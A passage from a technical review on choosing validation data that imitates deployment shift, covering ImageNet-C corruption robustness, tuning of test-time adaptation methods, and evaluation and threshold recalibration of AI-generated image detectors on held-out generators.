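Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021), in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, examined how much apparent robustness comes from such resemblance, in this case between training augmentations and test corruptions. Researchers had been careful to remove augmentations that exactly matched a test corruption. In a small experiment on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small images in ten classes, they trained models with various augmentations, not including motion blur. Models trained with geometric changes did much better on motion blur than a model trained on clean images, while those trained with colour changes gained nothing. The training procedure overlays several altered copies of an image, and overlaying shifted copies creates an effect that looks like blur.

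To measure resemblance, Mintun and colleagues describe each alteration by its effect on a neural network. They apply the alteration to a set of images, subtract the features of the original images from those of the altered ones, and average the differences. The result, f(t), represents alteration t. Their minimal sample distance between an augmentation method and a corruption is

d = min over a of ‖f(a) − average of f(c)‖,

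where a runs over a large sample of the augmentation method's outputs (100,000 in their experiments) and c over random versions of the corruption. It measures how close the method ever gets to the corruption, even if most of its outputs are nothing like it.

Mintun and colleagues tested taking the closest output against comparing averages, which is what Napoli and White do when they split data by the maximum mean discrepancy. They trained models on a mixture of impulse noise and motion blur, and tested them on impulse noise. As they reduced the share of impulse noise, the distance between the averages grew steadily, but a few similar examples in training were enough to keep the error low until the share was almost zero.

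They then trained models with 512 combinations of nine simple augmentations. For 12 of the 15 corruptions, the rank correlation between this distance and the model's error was above 0.6, so models tended to make fewer errors on corruptions that resembled something in their training. The measure failed for brightness, perhaps because brightness already varies so much between photographs.

If resemblance explains part of a method's success, that success should shrink on corruptions that look different. To create ImageNet-C-bar, Mintun and colleagues built 30 new corruptions and kept the ten furthest from ImageNet-C in the feature space they used. They adjusted the severities so that a model with ordinary training would have about the same error on both sets, and they fixed the procedure before looking at the augmentation methods' results. The figures are average errors in percent, and the advantage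 is over ordinary training.

| Training method | Error, ImageNet-C | Error, ImageNet-C-bar | Advantage, ImageNet-C | Advantage, ImageNet-C-bar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 58.1 | 57.7 | – | – |
| AutoAugment | 55.0 | 55.7 | 3.1 | 2.0 |
| Stylized-ImageNet | 52.4 | 55.8 | 5.7 | 1.9 |
| Patch Gaussian | 49.3 | 56.6 | 8.8 | 1.1 |
| AugMix | 49.2 | 52.4 | 8.9 | 5.3 |
| ANT | 48.8 | 53.9 | 9.3 | 3.8 |
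| DeepAugment | 46.6 | 51.0 | 11.5 | 6.7 |
| DeepAugment with AugMix | 41.0 | 48.3 | 17.1 | 9.4 |

On the new set, every method lost part of its advantage. Patch Gaussian, which adds noise to square patches of an image, lost most of it. AugMix, which overlays differently altered copies of an image, had almost the same error as Patch Gaussian on ImageNet-C, but its error was 4.2 points lower on the new set. The broader methods generally kept more of their advantage, presumably because they are more likely to produce something that resembles a new corruption.

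The ranking of methods transferred from ImageNet-C to ImageNet-C-bar better than their scores did. The rank correlation between errors on the two sets is 0.88, and the same method is best on both, so a developer who used ImageNet-C to choose from the whole list would have had no regret on ImageNet-C-bar. A developer choosing only between Patch Gaussian and AutoAugment would have picked the worse one, because Patch Gaussian beat AutoAugment by 5.7 points on ImageNet-C but lost to it by 0.9 on ImageNet-C-bar. The same reversal occurred on the CIFAR-10 versions, where Patch Gaussian's lead of 2.4 points became a deficit of 2.8.

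Mintun and colleagues checked whether the new corruptions are just harder for strong models by testing five robust models that don't rely mainly on augmentation. Three did better on ImageNet-C-bar, by 2.3 to 3.4 points, and the other two did worse, by 0.1 and 1.1 points. This supports resemblance as the main cause. It can't be the whole cause, because Stylized-ImageNet, which repaints training images in the style of paintings, doesn't look like any of the corruptions and still lost most of its advantage.

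The new corruptions aren't completely different from the old ones either. All the augmentation methods did well on one of them, a scattering of dark pixels, which is conceptually similar to the bright pixels of impulse noise. Without that corruption and a checkerboard pattern, AutoAugment and Patch Gaussian would have had errors of 57.3% and 57.2%, almost the same as the 57.4% of ordinary training. With only ten corruptions in the test, replacing two can change whether a method appears better than ordinary training.

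Mintun and colleagues suggest treating the corruptions themselves as a dataset. ImageNet-C has 50,000 images per corruption but only 15 kinds of corruption, a tiny sample of the ways a photograph can be corrupted. They recommend using validation corruptions that don't resemble the test corruptions, and say the four validation corruptions supplied with ImageNet-C are too similar to the test ones to be suitable.

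### From artificial to natural shifts

Natural changes in image data may not resemble any synthetic corruption. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* compares the two kinds of shift using 204 ImageNet models. The researchers used standard models to fit a line that predicts a model's accuracy on shifted data from its accuracy on unshifted data. A model's effective robustness is the amount by which its accuracy on shifted data exceeds this prediction. If the line predicts 60% and the model reaches 63%, its effective robustness is 3 percentage points.

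This is a useful quantity for judging a proxy. Ordinary validation already supplies the prediction from the line, so corruptions are worth adding only if they show which models will do better or worse than predicted. These are the correlations between effective robustness to corruptions and to four natural shifts, for models that weren't part of the fitted line:

| Natural shift | Correlation |
|---|---|
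| ImageNetV2, the new test set built by Recht and colleagues | 0.24 |
| ObjectNet, everyday objects in varied scenes | −0.01 |
| Frames from ImageNet videos | 0.61 |
| Frames from YouTube videos | 0.52 |

For the two photo collections, validating on corrupted images added little or nothing to ordinary validation. It was more useful for video frames, perhaps because they often contain motion blur and compression. Training on corrupted images also improved accuracy on the YouTube frames in a few cases. A ResNet-50 trained with JPEG compression was 6.3 points more accurate on those frames than an ordinary ResNet-50, but training on corrupted images didn't consistently help with the other natural shifts.

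Some single corruptions, including brightness and Gaussian blur (one of the four validation corruptions), predicted natural robustness better than the average of many corruptions, but none predicted it consistently across the shifts. Training on brightness or Gaussian blur also didn't produce much effective robustness to new photo collections, so good performance on a corruption can be a sign of robustness even if training on that corruption does little to improve it.

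Other research from the same period found that augmentation did help with some natural shifts. DeepAugment combined with AugMix had an effective robustness of 11.2 points on ImageNet-R, a collection of paintings, sculptures and other renditions of ImageNet objects. Mintun and colleagues propose that both findings could be right if the natural shifts differ in how closely they resemble the artificial ones. They didn't test this on natural images, but if their explanation is correct, developers should look for corruptions that resemble the real images they expect.

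### Tuning a model that adjusts itself

All of these models stay fixed once training ends. In test-time adaptation, a model keeps adjusting to unlabelled images as they arrive. This can compensate for an unforeseen shift, but developers must choose the procedure's settings before they know what the images will look like.

Schneider, Rusak and colleagues (2020), in *Improving robustness against common corruptions by covariate shift adaptation*, used a simple form of adaptation. (They are a different group from the Schneider and colleagues who studied overtuning.) Many image networks contain batch normalization layers, which subtract an average from each internal signal and divide by its spread. The network normally uses averages from its training images, which no longer fit if the new images are noisy or blurred. The method replaces each one with a mixture of old and new:

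average used = N / (N + n) × training average + n / (N + n) × test average,

where n is the number of test images available and N sets how much to trust the training data. With N = 16 and eight test images, the new images get a third of the weight. The method mixes the spreads in the same way.

For groups of eight images, the researchers tried values of N from 1 to 1,024 and chose the one with the lowest mCE on the four validation corruptions. ResNet-50's mCE on the 15 test corruptions fell from 76.7 without adaptation to 65.0. With all 50,000 images of a corruption available, it fell to 62.2, and the method no longer needed the training averages. The scores are now mainly of historical interest, but the validation corruptions clearly worked as a proxy for the test corruptions. Choosing N was also easy, since the researchers recommend any value between 8 and 128 for groups of fewer than 32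 images, so the validation corruptions were mostly needed to rule out extreme values.

The validation corruptions were much less useful for forecasting accuracy. The researchers measured how far each corruption shifted the network's internal averages and spreads, then fitted a line to predict accuracy from this distance. A line fitted to a family's validation corruption mispredicted accuracy on that family's test corruptions by around 5 to 15 percentage points.

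Adaptation did not help every network either. It raised the mCE of a large network pretrained on 3.5 billion Instagram images from 45.7 to 47.3. For such a model, the more important choice is whether to adapt at all.

### When settings fail outside the scenario they came from

In the ImageNet-C experiments, each group of images shares one corruption but contains a mixture of classes. A vehicle's camera may instead record a hundred similar frames of one object. Boudiaf, Mueller and colleagues (2022) included such cases when they tuned and tested adaptation methods in *Parameter-free Online Test-time Adaptation*.

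They pooled all 19 ImageNet-C corruptions and used nine for validation and ten for testing. They then created 12 validation scenarios, one for each combination of dataset (clean images, corrupted images, or an easier version of the corrupted images with only 16 classes), class balance (balanced or unbalanced), and image order (random or in related groups).

One method Boudiaf and colleagues examined, TENT, adjusts a network to make its predictions more confident. If every image in a group shows a dog, the quickest way to do this is to favour "dog" for every image, which can cause errors if the next group contains cats. They chose TENT's settings in each scenario and tested them in the others. In the worst cases, accuracy was 66 percentage points lower than with no adaptation. This failure can't be detected from the unlabelled data. In one example with three learning rates, the model's confidence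 rose with all three, but its accuracy collapsed with two of them.

Tuning over many scenarios is the obvious remedy. For each method, Boudiaf and colleagues chose the settings with the best average accuracy over all 12 and kept them for seven test scenarios, which included new photographs and video. They also tried the same settings on a second ResNet-50 from a different source, trained on the same data with only minor differences. These are average accuracies over the seven test scenarios, in percent:

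| Method | ResNet-50 used for tuning | Second ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 52.1 | 53.4 |
| AdaBN (new batch normalization averages) | 49.3 | 50.4 |
| TENT | 49.7 | 28.5 |
| LAME | 55.7 | 57.7 |

On the first network, broad tuning kept TENT from failing badly but didn't make it worth using. On the second, TENT scored 25 points lower than no adaptation. Two other existing methods matched no adaptation on the first network and fell 7.9 and 2.6 points below it on the second. The 12 scenarios varied the corruption, the balance of classes and the order of images, but not the network. A proxy shift can cover changes in the images thoroughly and still miss a change of network, which developers face whenever a supplier updates a model.

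LAME, proposed by Boudiaf and colleagues, leaves the network unchanged and corrects the predictions within each group so that similar images tend to get the same label. Its only setting is the number of similar images to compare, which has three possible values, so there is less room for tuning errors. However, its gains come from grouped images and unbalanced classes. On randomly ordered images with balanced classes, it doesn't help and can lose about half a point. Three of the seven test scenarios use grouped images, so a developer who expects none should give LAME's average less weight.

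### A case for ordinary validation after adaptation

More encouragingly, Kim, Sun and colleagues (2023) found that test-time adaptation can make in-distribution accuracy a good guide to accuracy under shift, even where it was a poor one before (*Test-Time Adaptation Induces Stronger Accuracy and Agreement-on-the-Line*).

Without adaptation, models with 92% to 95% accuracy on CIFAR-10 scored from 10% to 50% on a version with Gaussian noise. In-distribution accuracy explained 39% of the variation in shifted accuracy (R² = 0.39). Adaptation with TENT raised R² to 1.0, rounded. On Camelyon17, the tumour images from different hospitals, it raised R² from 0.33 to 0.97. Models that used the same method with different learning rates, batch sizes or numbers of steps also fell close to a single line.

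The explanation starts from a simple case. Suppose two classes form clouds of points centred at μ and −μ, with the same spread Σ. A linear classifier with weights θ is then right with probability Φ(m), where

m = θᵀμ / √(θᵀΣθ)

and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Suppose a shift multiplies the centres by α and the standard deviation in every direction by γ, without changing the directions. The accuracy becomes Φ((α/γ) × m). The factor α/γ is the same for every classifier, so the classifier with the largest m is best both before and after the shift. If the shift also turns the centres or reshapes the clouds, this guarantee disappears.

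Kim and colleagues found that adaptation brings real networks close to the simple case. They compared the directions of the class centres in the networks' features between clean and noisy images. The cosine similarity, which is 1 when two directions are identical, rose from 0.69 without adaptation to 0.99 with it. They did not prove that adaptation must have this effect, but they found the stronger correlation across nine shifts and seven adaptation methods.

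Kim and colleagues measure in-distribution accuracy while a model adapts to a stream of ordinary images, which may expose a learning rate that makes the model collapse. On CIFAR-10-C, the corrupted version of CIFAR-10, the models they selected this way were less than one point below the best available. This method would let developers choose adaptation settings with labelled data they already have.

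This doesn't necessarily contradict Boudiaf and colleagues, whose worst failures occurred with grouped images and unbalanced classes. If the ordinary images arrive in random order and the future ones arrive in groups, validating on the ordinary images wouldn't reveal the problem. A line can also be used to rank the adapted models without showing that any of them is better than the original. Kim and colleagues found strong lines both where adaptation raised accuracy and where it lowered it.

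To judge the size of the gain, they estimate accuracy under shift from how often pairs of models agree on the unlabelled images. For Gaussian noise on CIFAR-10, TENT reduced the error of these estimates from 12.0 to 2.3 points. But noise is a favourable case. In ODP-Bench, a 2025 comparison of methods that predict accuracy on unlabelled test data, the methods did well on synthetic corruptions and generally failed on natural shifts. A developer who checks such a method only on corruptions would therefore overestimate how well it works on natural shifts.

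### Tuning without test labels

Published scores for adaptation methods often depend on settings that a developer could not have found. *Realistic Evaluation of Test-Time Adaptation Algorithms* (Cygert, Sójka and colleagues, 2024) re-evaluated existing methods using selection rules that don't need test labels. Some recent methods that had been reported as the best did worse than older ones under these rules. The unsupervised rules worked reasonably well in most scenarios, but the only rules that worked consistently used either a few labelled test images or the pretraining data. This fits the results on WILDS, where a hundred labels from the new hospital or cameras removed most of the regret.

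Researchers still tune on the four validation corruptions in 2026. *Test-Time Generalized Category Discovery* (2026) studies models that must recognize known classes and group images of new classes while adapting to corrupted images. The researchers tuned every competing method on the four validation corruptions of CIFAR-100-C, which has 100 classes, and kept those settings for every benchmark, including ImageNet-C and a set of corrupted bird photographs. This keeps the test corruptions out of tuning and treats the competing methods alike. But the settings have to carry over to different images and classes as well as different corruptions, and only the change in corruptions is mild. The researchers also varied one setting at a time, so they could have missed settings that work well only in combination.

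The four corruptions can also serve as an extra test if nobody has tuned on them. *Later Is Better* (2026) proposes speeding up an image model by discarding more of its intermediate data in later layers than in earlier ones. Compared with discarding the same amount throughout, this raised accuracy by an average of 1.17 points on the 15 standard corruptions and 1.66 on the other four. The gain was 2.57 points for spatter and 2.30 for speckle noise, but only 0.71 for Gaussian blur. With only four corruptions, the average depends heavily on which ones are included.

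## Detectors of AI-generated images: holding out generators

A detector of AI-generated images scores how likely each picture is to be synthetic. Developers train it on real photographs and on images from the generators they have, but users will also run it on images from later generators. Companies keep releasing new ones, and forgers can switch to whichever one detectors miss. Developers can be sure that a deployment shift will come, but they can't know what traces the next generator will leave in its images. The natural way to create a proxy shift is to hold out some of the generators they already have.

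### From one generator to the others

*CNN-Generated Images Are Surprisingly Easy to Spot... for Now* (Wang et al., 2020) trained a ResNet-50 detector on photographs of 20 kinds of object and on images from one generator, ProGAN. ProGAN is a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which one network makes images and another tries to tell them from real ones. The detector also recognized images from other GANs. Augmenting the training images with random changes, such as blur and JPEG compression, helped by keeping the detector from relying on traces that ordinary processing removes.

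Much of this result did not hold for later generators. Yang, Goenawan and colleagues, in *Your AI-Generated Image Detector Can Secretly Achieve SOTA Accuracy, If Calibrated* (2026), report this detector's accuracy on 16 sources of generated images. (They are a different group from the Yang and colleagues who studied worst-group accuracy.) It scored 100% on ProGAN and averaged 86.2% on seven other GAN sources. It averaged only 53.7% on the other eight sources, where guessing would give 50%. Most of those eight were diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it step by step.

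Adding images from a diffusion model to the training data doesn't necessarily help a detector catch images from unseen generators, even other GANs. In *Is Artificial Intelligence Generated Image Detection a Solved Problem?*, Li, Yan and colleagues (2025) introduced AIGIBench, a benchmark with 25 test sets, and retrained 11 detectors on images from ProGAN and Stable Diffusion 1.4. The 2020 detector then caught 95.3% of ProGAN's images but only 0.7% to 9.1% of those from each of four newer GANs. It rarely labelled real images as fake, so its threshold may have been much too strict, but with that threshold it would miss almost all images from those four GANs in use.

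### Ways to choose the held-out generators

Many generators are versions of one another, so a developer who holds out five of thirty at random may validate a detector on generators that closely resemble those in its training data. Random selection treats known and future generators as draws from one population, but future ones may be less similar. A copy of the 2020 detector, trained on images from Stable Diffusion 1.4, scored 99.9% on version 1.5 and 55.1% on Midjourney, according to Yang and colleagues. Including version 1.5 in the validation set would make the detector seem more accurate on unfamiliar generators than it is.

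Holding out a whole family avoids such near-copies, as long as the families reflect what detectors respond to. In Li and colleagues' experiments, the detector SAFE caught 90% to 99% of the images from the same four newer GANs. It caught only 0.8%, 28.9% and 3.3% of the images from three face-swapping programs, which also use GANs but put a new face into an existing photograph. Grouping generators by architecture would have put all seven in one family.

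Many generators also share components, such as the autoencoder that turns a generator's compressed internal representation into pixels. An autoencoder might leave the same traces in images from every generator that uses it, so developers could hold out all the generators that share a particular autoencoder.

The remaining option is to order generators by release date, train on the older ones and validate on the newer ones. This comes closest to the developers' real situation because it uses only what they could have had at the time. *Online Detection of AI-Generated Images* (Epstein, Jain and colleagues, 2023) follows historical release dates, training on the generators available at each point and testing on the next ones released. AI-GenBench, a 2025 benchmark, also tests detectors on generators released after those in the training data. As with flight delays, validating this way removes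 the most recent examples from training.

Newer generators seem harder to detect. In *How well are open sourced AI-generated image detection models out-of-the-box*, Ren, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested 23 pretrained detectors on images from 291 generators. Average accuracy fell from about 79% for generators released in 2020 and 2021 to about 38% for those from 2024. A detector that called every image real would score 50% on a balanced test, so these figures probably count only generated images. Many of these detectors were trained on older generators such as ProGAN, so newer generators are usually also unfamiliar to them, and the decline mixes the two effects.

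None of these experiments tests whether tuning on held-out generators produces better detectors. Li and colleagues kept each detector's original hyperparameters, Ren and colleagues used finished detectors without tuning them, and Epstein and colleagues and AI-GenBench measure how well detectors trained on some generators work on others. A direct test, similar to DomainBed, would choose settings once on held-out generators and once on familiar ones, then compare the two detectors on a third group of generators. Until someone runs this test, the evidence has to come from using published scores to work out which detector each kind of validation would have selected.

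### Whether resemblance predicts difficulty

*REALIS* (Gushchin, Abud and colleagues, 2026) provides the best data for holding out generators. It contains 1.43 million real and generated images, with the generated ones coming from 42 generators. To keep detectors from exploiting differences in subject matter between real and generated images, the researchers had a model describe each real photograph, turned the description into a prompt and gave it to three or four generators. A photograph and all the images derived from it are in the same part of the dataset, so a detector is never trained on one and tested on another.

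The generators were divided by architecture and image quality into training, validation, test and a final set called Expert, with each set intended to be harder than the last. Some generators appear in several sets, so familiar and unfamiliar ones can be compared. Nine proprietary generators appear only in Expert.

The main measure is the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen generated image gets a higher score than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing gives 50% and perfect separation gives 100%. The AUC doesn't depend on a threshold, so it measures only how well a detector ranks images.

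Whether a generator was in the training data didn't explain how hard it was to detect. Playground v2.5 was held out of training, yet it was among the easiest generators in the test set to detect, with a higher AUC than several training generators. A developer who happened to validate on it would have concluded that the detector worked well on unfamiliar generators.

Sharing an autoencoder didn't predict difficulty either. Kandinsky 5 and Z-Image-Turbo use the autoencoder of the FLUX generators but were much harder to detect than FLUX.1-dev. Speed was also a poor predictor. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large-Turbo, a version trained to need fewer steps, was easier to detect than the slower original, while Z-Image-Turbo, another fast model, was among the hardest. Gushchin and colleagues point out that such comparisons can't separate the effects of architecture, training and image selection. The comparisons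 do show that a developer can't rely on one shared component to find a representative held-out generator.

Which generators are hard to detect also depends on the detector. Imagen 4 was among the hardest for the pretrained detectors that Ren and colleagues tested, with an average accuracy of 19%. The closely related Imagen 4 Ultra was relatively easy for detectors trained on REALIS, even though they had never trained on its images. Part of this difference arises because the first result is measured by accuracy, which depends on a threshold, and the second by AUC, which doesn't. Still, a list of hard generators based on older detectors may be a poor guide to choosing validation data for newer ones.

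### Why one held-out generator is not enough

FreqNet, a detector that looks for traces of generation in an image's frequencies, performed poorly on many REALIS generators but had the highest AUC of the 14 trained detectors on Kandinsky 5. A developer who validated on Kandinsky 5 alone would therefore have chosen FreqNet. Its AUC on the open-source part of Expert was 63.3%, compared with 86.9% for another detector, DIRE, so the selection regret would have been at least 23 points.

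More images from Kandinsky 5 would only have measured the same misleading advantage more precisely. A reliable comparison needs more generators. Suppose detector A is 3 points better than B on average, but the difference varies between generators with a standard deviation of 10 points. If the variation follows a normal distribution, A will lead on a single held-out generator only about 62% of the time. With 16 independent generators, the standard error of the average difference is 10/√16 = 2.5 points, and A will have the higher average about 88% of the time. Sixteen versions of Stable Diffusion would give much less information because they aren't independent.

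In *GenSyn10*, Khan, Anwar and Hassan (2026) trained 17 networks to tell the real photographs in CIFAR-10 from images made by three recent generators, then tested them on a held-out fourth, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large. They used the same prompts and processing for all four generators and shrank every image to 32 by 32 pixels, so little besides the generator changed. Accuracy ranged from 97.3% to 99.9% on the familiar generators, but from 79.2% to 96.1% on the new one.

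In-distribution scores were still useful. The network with the highest accuracy on the familiar generators scored only half a point below the best network on the new generator, and the two rankings had a correlation of about 0.72. Choosing with a held-out generator could therefore have improved accuracy on the new one by only half a point. But this is a single favourable case with tiny images, and Khan and colleagues acknowledge that one held-out generator can't represent every shift.

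### Image content, processing and online circulation

Amanzadi, Dehghanian and colleagues (2025) argue in *Redefining Generalization in Visual Domains* that detectors must cope with unfamiliar content as well as unfamiliar generators. Their detector, FusionDetect, combines features from DINOv2 with those from CLIP, a network trained to match images with captions. They compared it with other detectors on the GenImage, ImagiNet and Chameleon collections. Chameleon contains realistic pictures from online art communities.

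FusionDetect ranked eighth of 14 entries on GenImage, with 83.0% accuracy, but first on the other two benchmarks. The detector LASTED led on GenImage with 93.6% but scored only 61.4% on Chameleon, where FusionDetect scored 76.3%. A developer who chose LASTED by validating on GenImage would have scored about 15 points lower on Chameleon than with FusionDetect. Having several generators in the validation data didn't prevent this, since GenImage covers eight.

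FusionDetect had an advantage in this comparison because its training data included images generated from prompts based on Chameleon, so Chameleon's content was not entirely new to it. Amanzadi and colleagues removed this advantage over several competitors by retraining them on the same data, but LASTED's leading score came from its original version.

In REALIS, content mattered much less. Average AUC differed by about 31 points between the easiest and hardest generators but by only 5 points between categories of content. This doesn't refute Amanzadi and colleagues, because the REALIS images all went through the same collection and filtering, whereas GenImage and Chameleon differ in subject matter, picture quality and the source of their real photographs. Any of these differences could change the ranking of detectors.

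Websites also resize and recompress images when people share them. Gushchin and colleagues imitated this with 35 alterations, including JPEG compression, compression by neural networks and invisible watermarks, and applied a chain of one to five to each image. They kept some kinds of alteration out of training, as with the tuning corruptions for ImageNet-C, so detectors trained only with ordinary changes such as blur, noise and cropping.

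The published AUCs for ten of the detectors trained on REALIS make it possible to compare a change of generators with a change of processing. These are the rank correlations between their validation scores and their scores on the open-source part of Expert:

| Validation images | Expert, unprocessed | Expert, processed |
|---|---|---|
| Unprocessed | 0.98 | 0.68 |
| Processed | 0.61 | 0.96 |

The detectors ranked almost identically on the validation images and the harder Expert images when the processing matched, but the rankings changed considerably when it didn't. Someone choosing a detector by its score on unprocessed validation images would have picked DIRE, whose AUC on processed Expert images was below 66%. With processed validation images, they would have picked UFD, which uses CLIP features and reached 75.2%, more than nine points higher than DIRE and the best result of any trained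 detector.

That is the clearest evidence in this field for shifted validation, but it has limits. The same program altered both the validation and the test images, whereas a developer has to guess how websites will alter a picture. The ten detectors' validation AUCs also range from 63% to 98%, a much wider spread than is usual among candidates near the end of tuning.

Real social-media images provide a harder test. Konstantinidou, Karageorgiou and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating the Challenges of AI-Generated Image Detection in the Wild*, collected 10,000 real and generated pictures from Facebook, Instagram, LinkedIn and X. They retrained four detectors with and without augmentation and tested them on this set, on Chameleon and on Synthbuster, a benchmark whose real photographs are uncompressed. These are the AUCs, in percent:

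| Detector | Augmentation | Synthbuster | Chameleon | Social media |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DMID | No | 76.5 | 76.2 | 82.2 |
| DMID | Yes | 92.4 | 83.7 | 92.3 |
| RINE | No | 93.6 | 92.2 | 93.7 |
| RINE | Yes | 99.1 | 87.3 | 98.2 |
| NPR | No | 72.4 | 60.8 | 68.9 |
| NPR | Yes | 64.1 | 62.3 | 76.0 |
| SPAI | No | 94.8 | 82.7 | 91.5 |
| SPAI | Yes | 97.5 | 90.2 | 98.1 |

Developers who used Synthbuster to decide whether to augment would choose correctly for DMID and SPAI. For RINE they would choose augmentation, which helps on social media but lowers its score by 4.8 points on Chameleon. For NPR they would reject augmentation and lose 7.1 points on social media. Synthbuster was a better guide for choosing RINE's image encoder, the pretrained network that supplies its features. Of five encoders, the one that scored highest on Synthbuster was 0.8 points below the best encoder on Chameleon and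 1.7 points below the best on social media.

Li and colleagues found less benefit from augmentation, with common kinds helping only to a limited extent. The difference may be because they tried rotation, colour changes and masking, which resemble online processing less than compression and blur do. They also compared cropping test images with resizing them, because resizing can smooth away fine traces. Cropping raised overall accuracy, but mostly by reducing false alarms on real photographs. Detection of generated images often did not improve or got worse.

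### Whether detectors keep their rank across datasets

Ren and colleagues ran 23 detectors, which are versions of 16 methods, on 12 datasets that differ in generators, content and processing. They did not retrain or tune the detectors, and they used a threshold of 0.5 throughout. Several of the researchers listed an affiliation with Scam.ai, a company that works on detecting fakes.

Detectors' rankings on one dataset only moderately predicted their rankings on another. The rank correlations between pairs of datasets ranged from 0.01 to 0.87, with a median of 0.52. Rankings on GenImage, a common benchmark, had a correlation of 0.23 with rankings on MNW, which contains images from 46 generators, including recent commercial ones. The accuracy of one detector, SAFE, ranged from 3.2% to 99.8% across datasets.

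Validation can still pick a good detector when the correlation is low. One detector, Community-Forensics, came first on eight of the 12 datasets, so a developer who validated on any of those eight would have picked the winner on the other seven. Its average accuracy was 75% or 78%, depending on which of the paper's figures one uses. Its creators assembled training images from 4,803 generators and found that detectors generalized better as the number and variety of training generators grew. Holding out generators for validation can therefore hurt generalization, because it leaves fewer for training.

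Detectors with the same design also performed differently depending on their training data. Three versions of AIDE, trained on GenImage, ProGAN and Stable Diffusion 1.4, averaged 66%, 63% and 57% accuracy, respectively. On MNW they were about 50 points apart, so a validation result for one version may not hold for another.

The instability may come partly from the classification threshold. Some detectors had an AUC above 80% on a dataset but an accuracy below 50%, which means they usually scored generated images higher than real ones, but the threshold of 0.5 was in the wrong place. If the rankings are based on accuracy, as they seem to be, the low correlations reflect both real changes in how well detectors separate the images and failures that a new threshold would fix.

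### Checkpoints chosen on the test data

Published scores can also depend on when the researchers stopped training. In *Look Closer*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained detectors on small image patches, with a separate loss for each patch, and averaged the patch predictions to classify the whole image. They are unusually open about how they selected their checkpoints.

One training run of the Xception network on images from Stable Diffusion 1.4 has two scores on Chameleon. The checkpoint saved as the best scored 68.03%. The researchers also tested the run's checkpoints on Chameleon, and the highest score was 71.29%, which is a target-selected result. The difference of 3.26 points is close to the 3.87 points by which FusionDetect beat its nearest competitor on average. Zhang and colleagues caution that the 3.26-point difference shows how sensitive the score is to the choice of checkpoint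 and doesn't measure the bias in general.

Their main result on GenImage has the same weakness. A ResNet-50 trained on patches averaged 95.4% over eight generators, against 75.1% for one trained on whole images, but they had picked the patch-trained checkpoint for its average on those same eight. Checkpoint choice alone seems unlikely to explain a 20-point gap. Still, Zhang and colleagues don't claim that the comparison shows even whether training on patches helps or hurts, because they couldn't recover how every model had been selected. Contests such as the Deepfake Detection Challenge limit this problem by keeping their final test data hidden.

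### When the ranking holds but the threshold fails

On the new generator in GenSyn10, ConvNeXtV2 had the lowest accuracy of the 17 networks, 79.2%, but the highest AUC, 99.88%. It scored nearly every generated image higher than nearly every real one. But it scored the new generator's images lower than those from the training generators, and 42% of the new generator's images fell below the threshold. Only 0.01% of the real photographs were above it. The same happens on larger images in REALIS, where a detector called DMID had an AUC of about 92% on one version of FLUX but detected only 35% of its images at the default threshold.

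Yang and colleagues describe what a change of generator does to the threshold. A detector's raw score approximates

f(x) = log [P(generated | x) / P(real | x)],

so the default threshold is f(x) = 0, where both answers are equally likely. Suppose the real photographs stay the same. The best rule is then to call an image generated if

f(x) + log [p_new(x) / p_old(x)] + k > 0,

where p_new and p_old describe how common such an image is among new and old generated images, and k corrects for a change in the share of generated images. If that share falls from one half to 1%, k is log(1/99), or about −4.6, so the detector should demand much stronger evidence before it raises an alarm.

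Yang and colleagues assume that the middle term is roughly the same number, c, for all images from the new generator, so one adjustment to the threshold works for all of them. Taken literally, this is a strong assumption. If p_new is a constant multiple of p_old wherever the new images lie, the new images are a subset of the old kind, with no new traces. The theory therefore gives a reason to try moving the threshold, but how much this helps can only be measured by experiment.

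They tested nine detectors, using 100 images from the test data to set the threshold. With labels, they estimated how the scores of real and generated images were distributed and chose the threshold with the lowest sum of the false-alarm rate and the miss rate. Without labels, they looked for a point around which the scores balance. These are average accuracies on GenImage, in percent, for detectors trained on Stable Diffusion 1.4:

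| Detector | Default threshold | 100 labelled images | 100 unlabelled images |
|---|---|---|---|
| RINE | 81.8 | 97.9 | 97.6 |
| Effort | 91.4 | 96.6 | 96.3 |
| AIDE | 88.2 | 93.3 | 91.1 |
| Fusing | 76.2 | 90.2 | 80.9 |
| 2020 detector | 69.4 | 74.4 | 70.9 |

Recalibrating with labelled images raised the nine detectors' accuracy by an average of 8.2 points on GenImage and 6.5 on the benchmark of 16 sources. It worked well with only ten images. Recalibration also changed which detector was best. Effort led RINE by almost ten points at the default threshold, but RINE was ahead after recalibration. Developers who plan to recalibrate should therefore compare candidates by AUC or by their accuracy after recalibration.

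A new threshold can't fix a detector that no longer separates real images from generated ones. On the eight later generators where the 2020 detector had failed, recalibrating with labelled images raised its accuracy from 53.7% to only 63.2%. Recalibrating without labels can lower accuracy, as it did for the same detector on one diffusion model in GenImage, from 50.2% to 40.1%. Recalibration also only partly makes up for compression. JPEG compression cut AIDE's average accuracy on the 16 sources from 92.8% to 60.2%, and recalibrating with 100 labelled images raised it to 75.6%.

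These gains also depend on having images from the deployment shift. The percentages Yang and colleagues give imply a separate sample for each generator, whereas a website receives a mixture and doesn't know which generator made which image. The unlabelled method also has a problem when fakes are rare. In its basic form, the balance point is the average score, which lies between the scores of real and generated images if half the images are generated. If only 1% are, the average lies among the real photographs, and the detector would flag a large share of them. Yang and colleagues refine the rule to handle uncertain scores, but results on balanced test sets can't show whether it would work on a website where fakes are rare.

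If only the generator changes, developers can set a threshold without any images from the new one. If they choose the score that 1% of real photographs exceed, the false-alarm rate will stay near 1%. A detector that misses a share m of generated images at that rate has an AUC of at most 1 − 0.01 × m. ConvNeXtV2's AUC is 99.88%, so with this threshold it would miss at most about 12% of the new generator's images, instead of 42%.

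This approach fails when processing also changes the real photographs, and the direction of that change is hard to predict. In AIGIBench, most detectors still recognized real images after compression and resampling but missed many more generated ones. In REALIS, processing also caused many more false alarms. Developers then need real photographs from the platforms where the detector will run. A hundred photographs are too few to set a false-alarm rate of 1%, because the threshold would depend on the one or two highest scores.

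## Speech and video forgery contests: public development data and a hidden test

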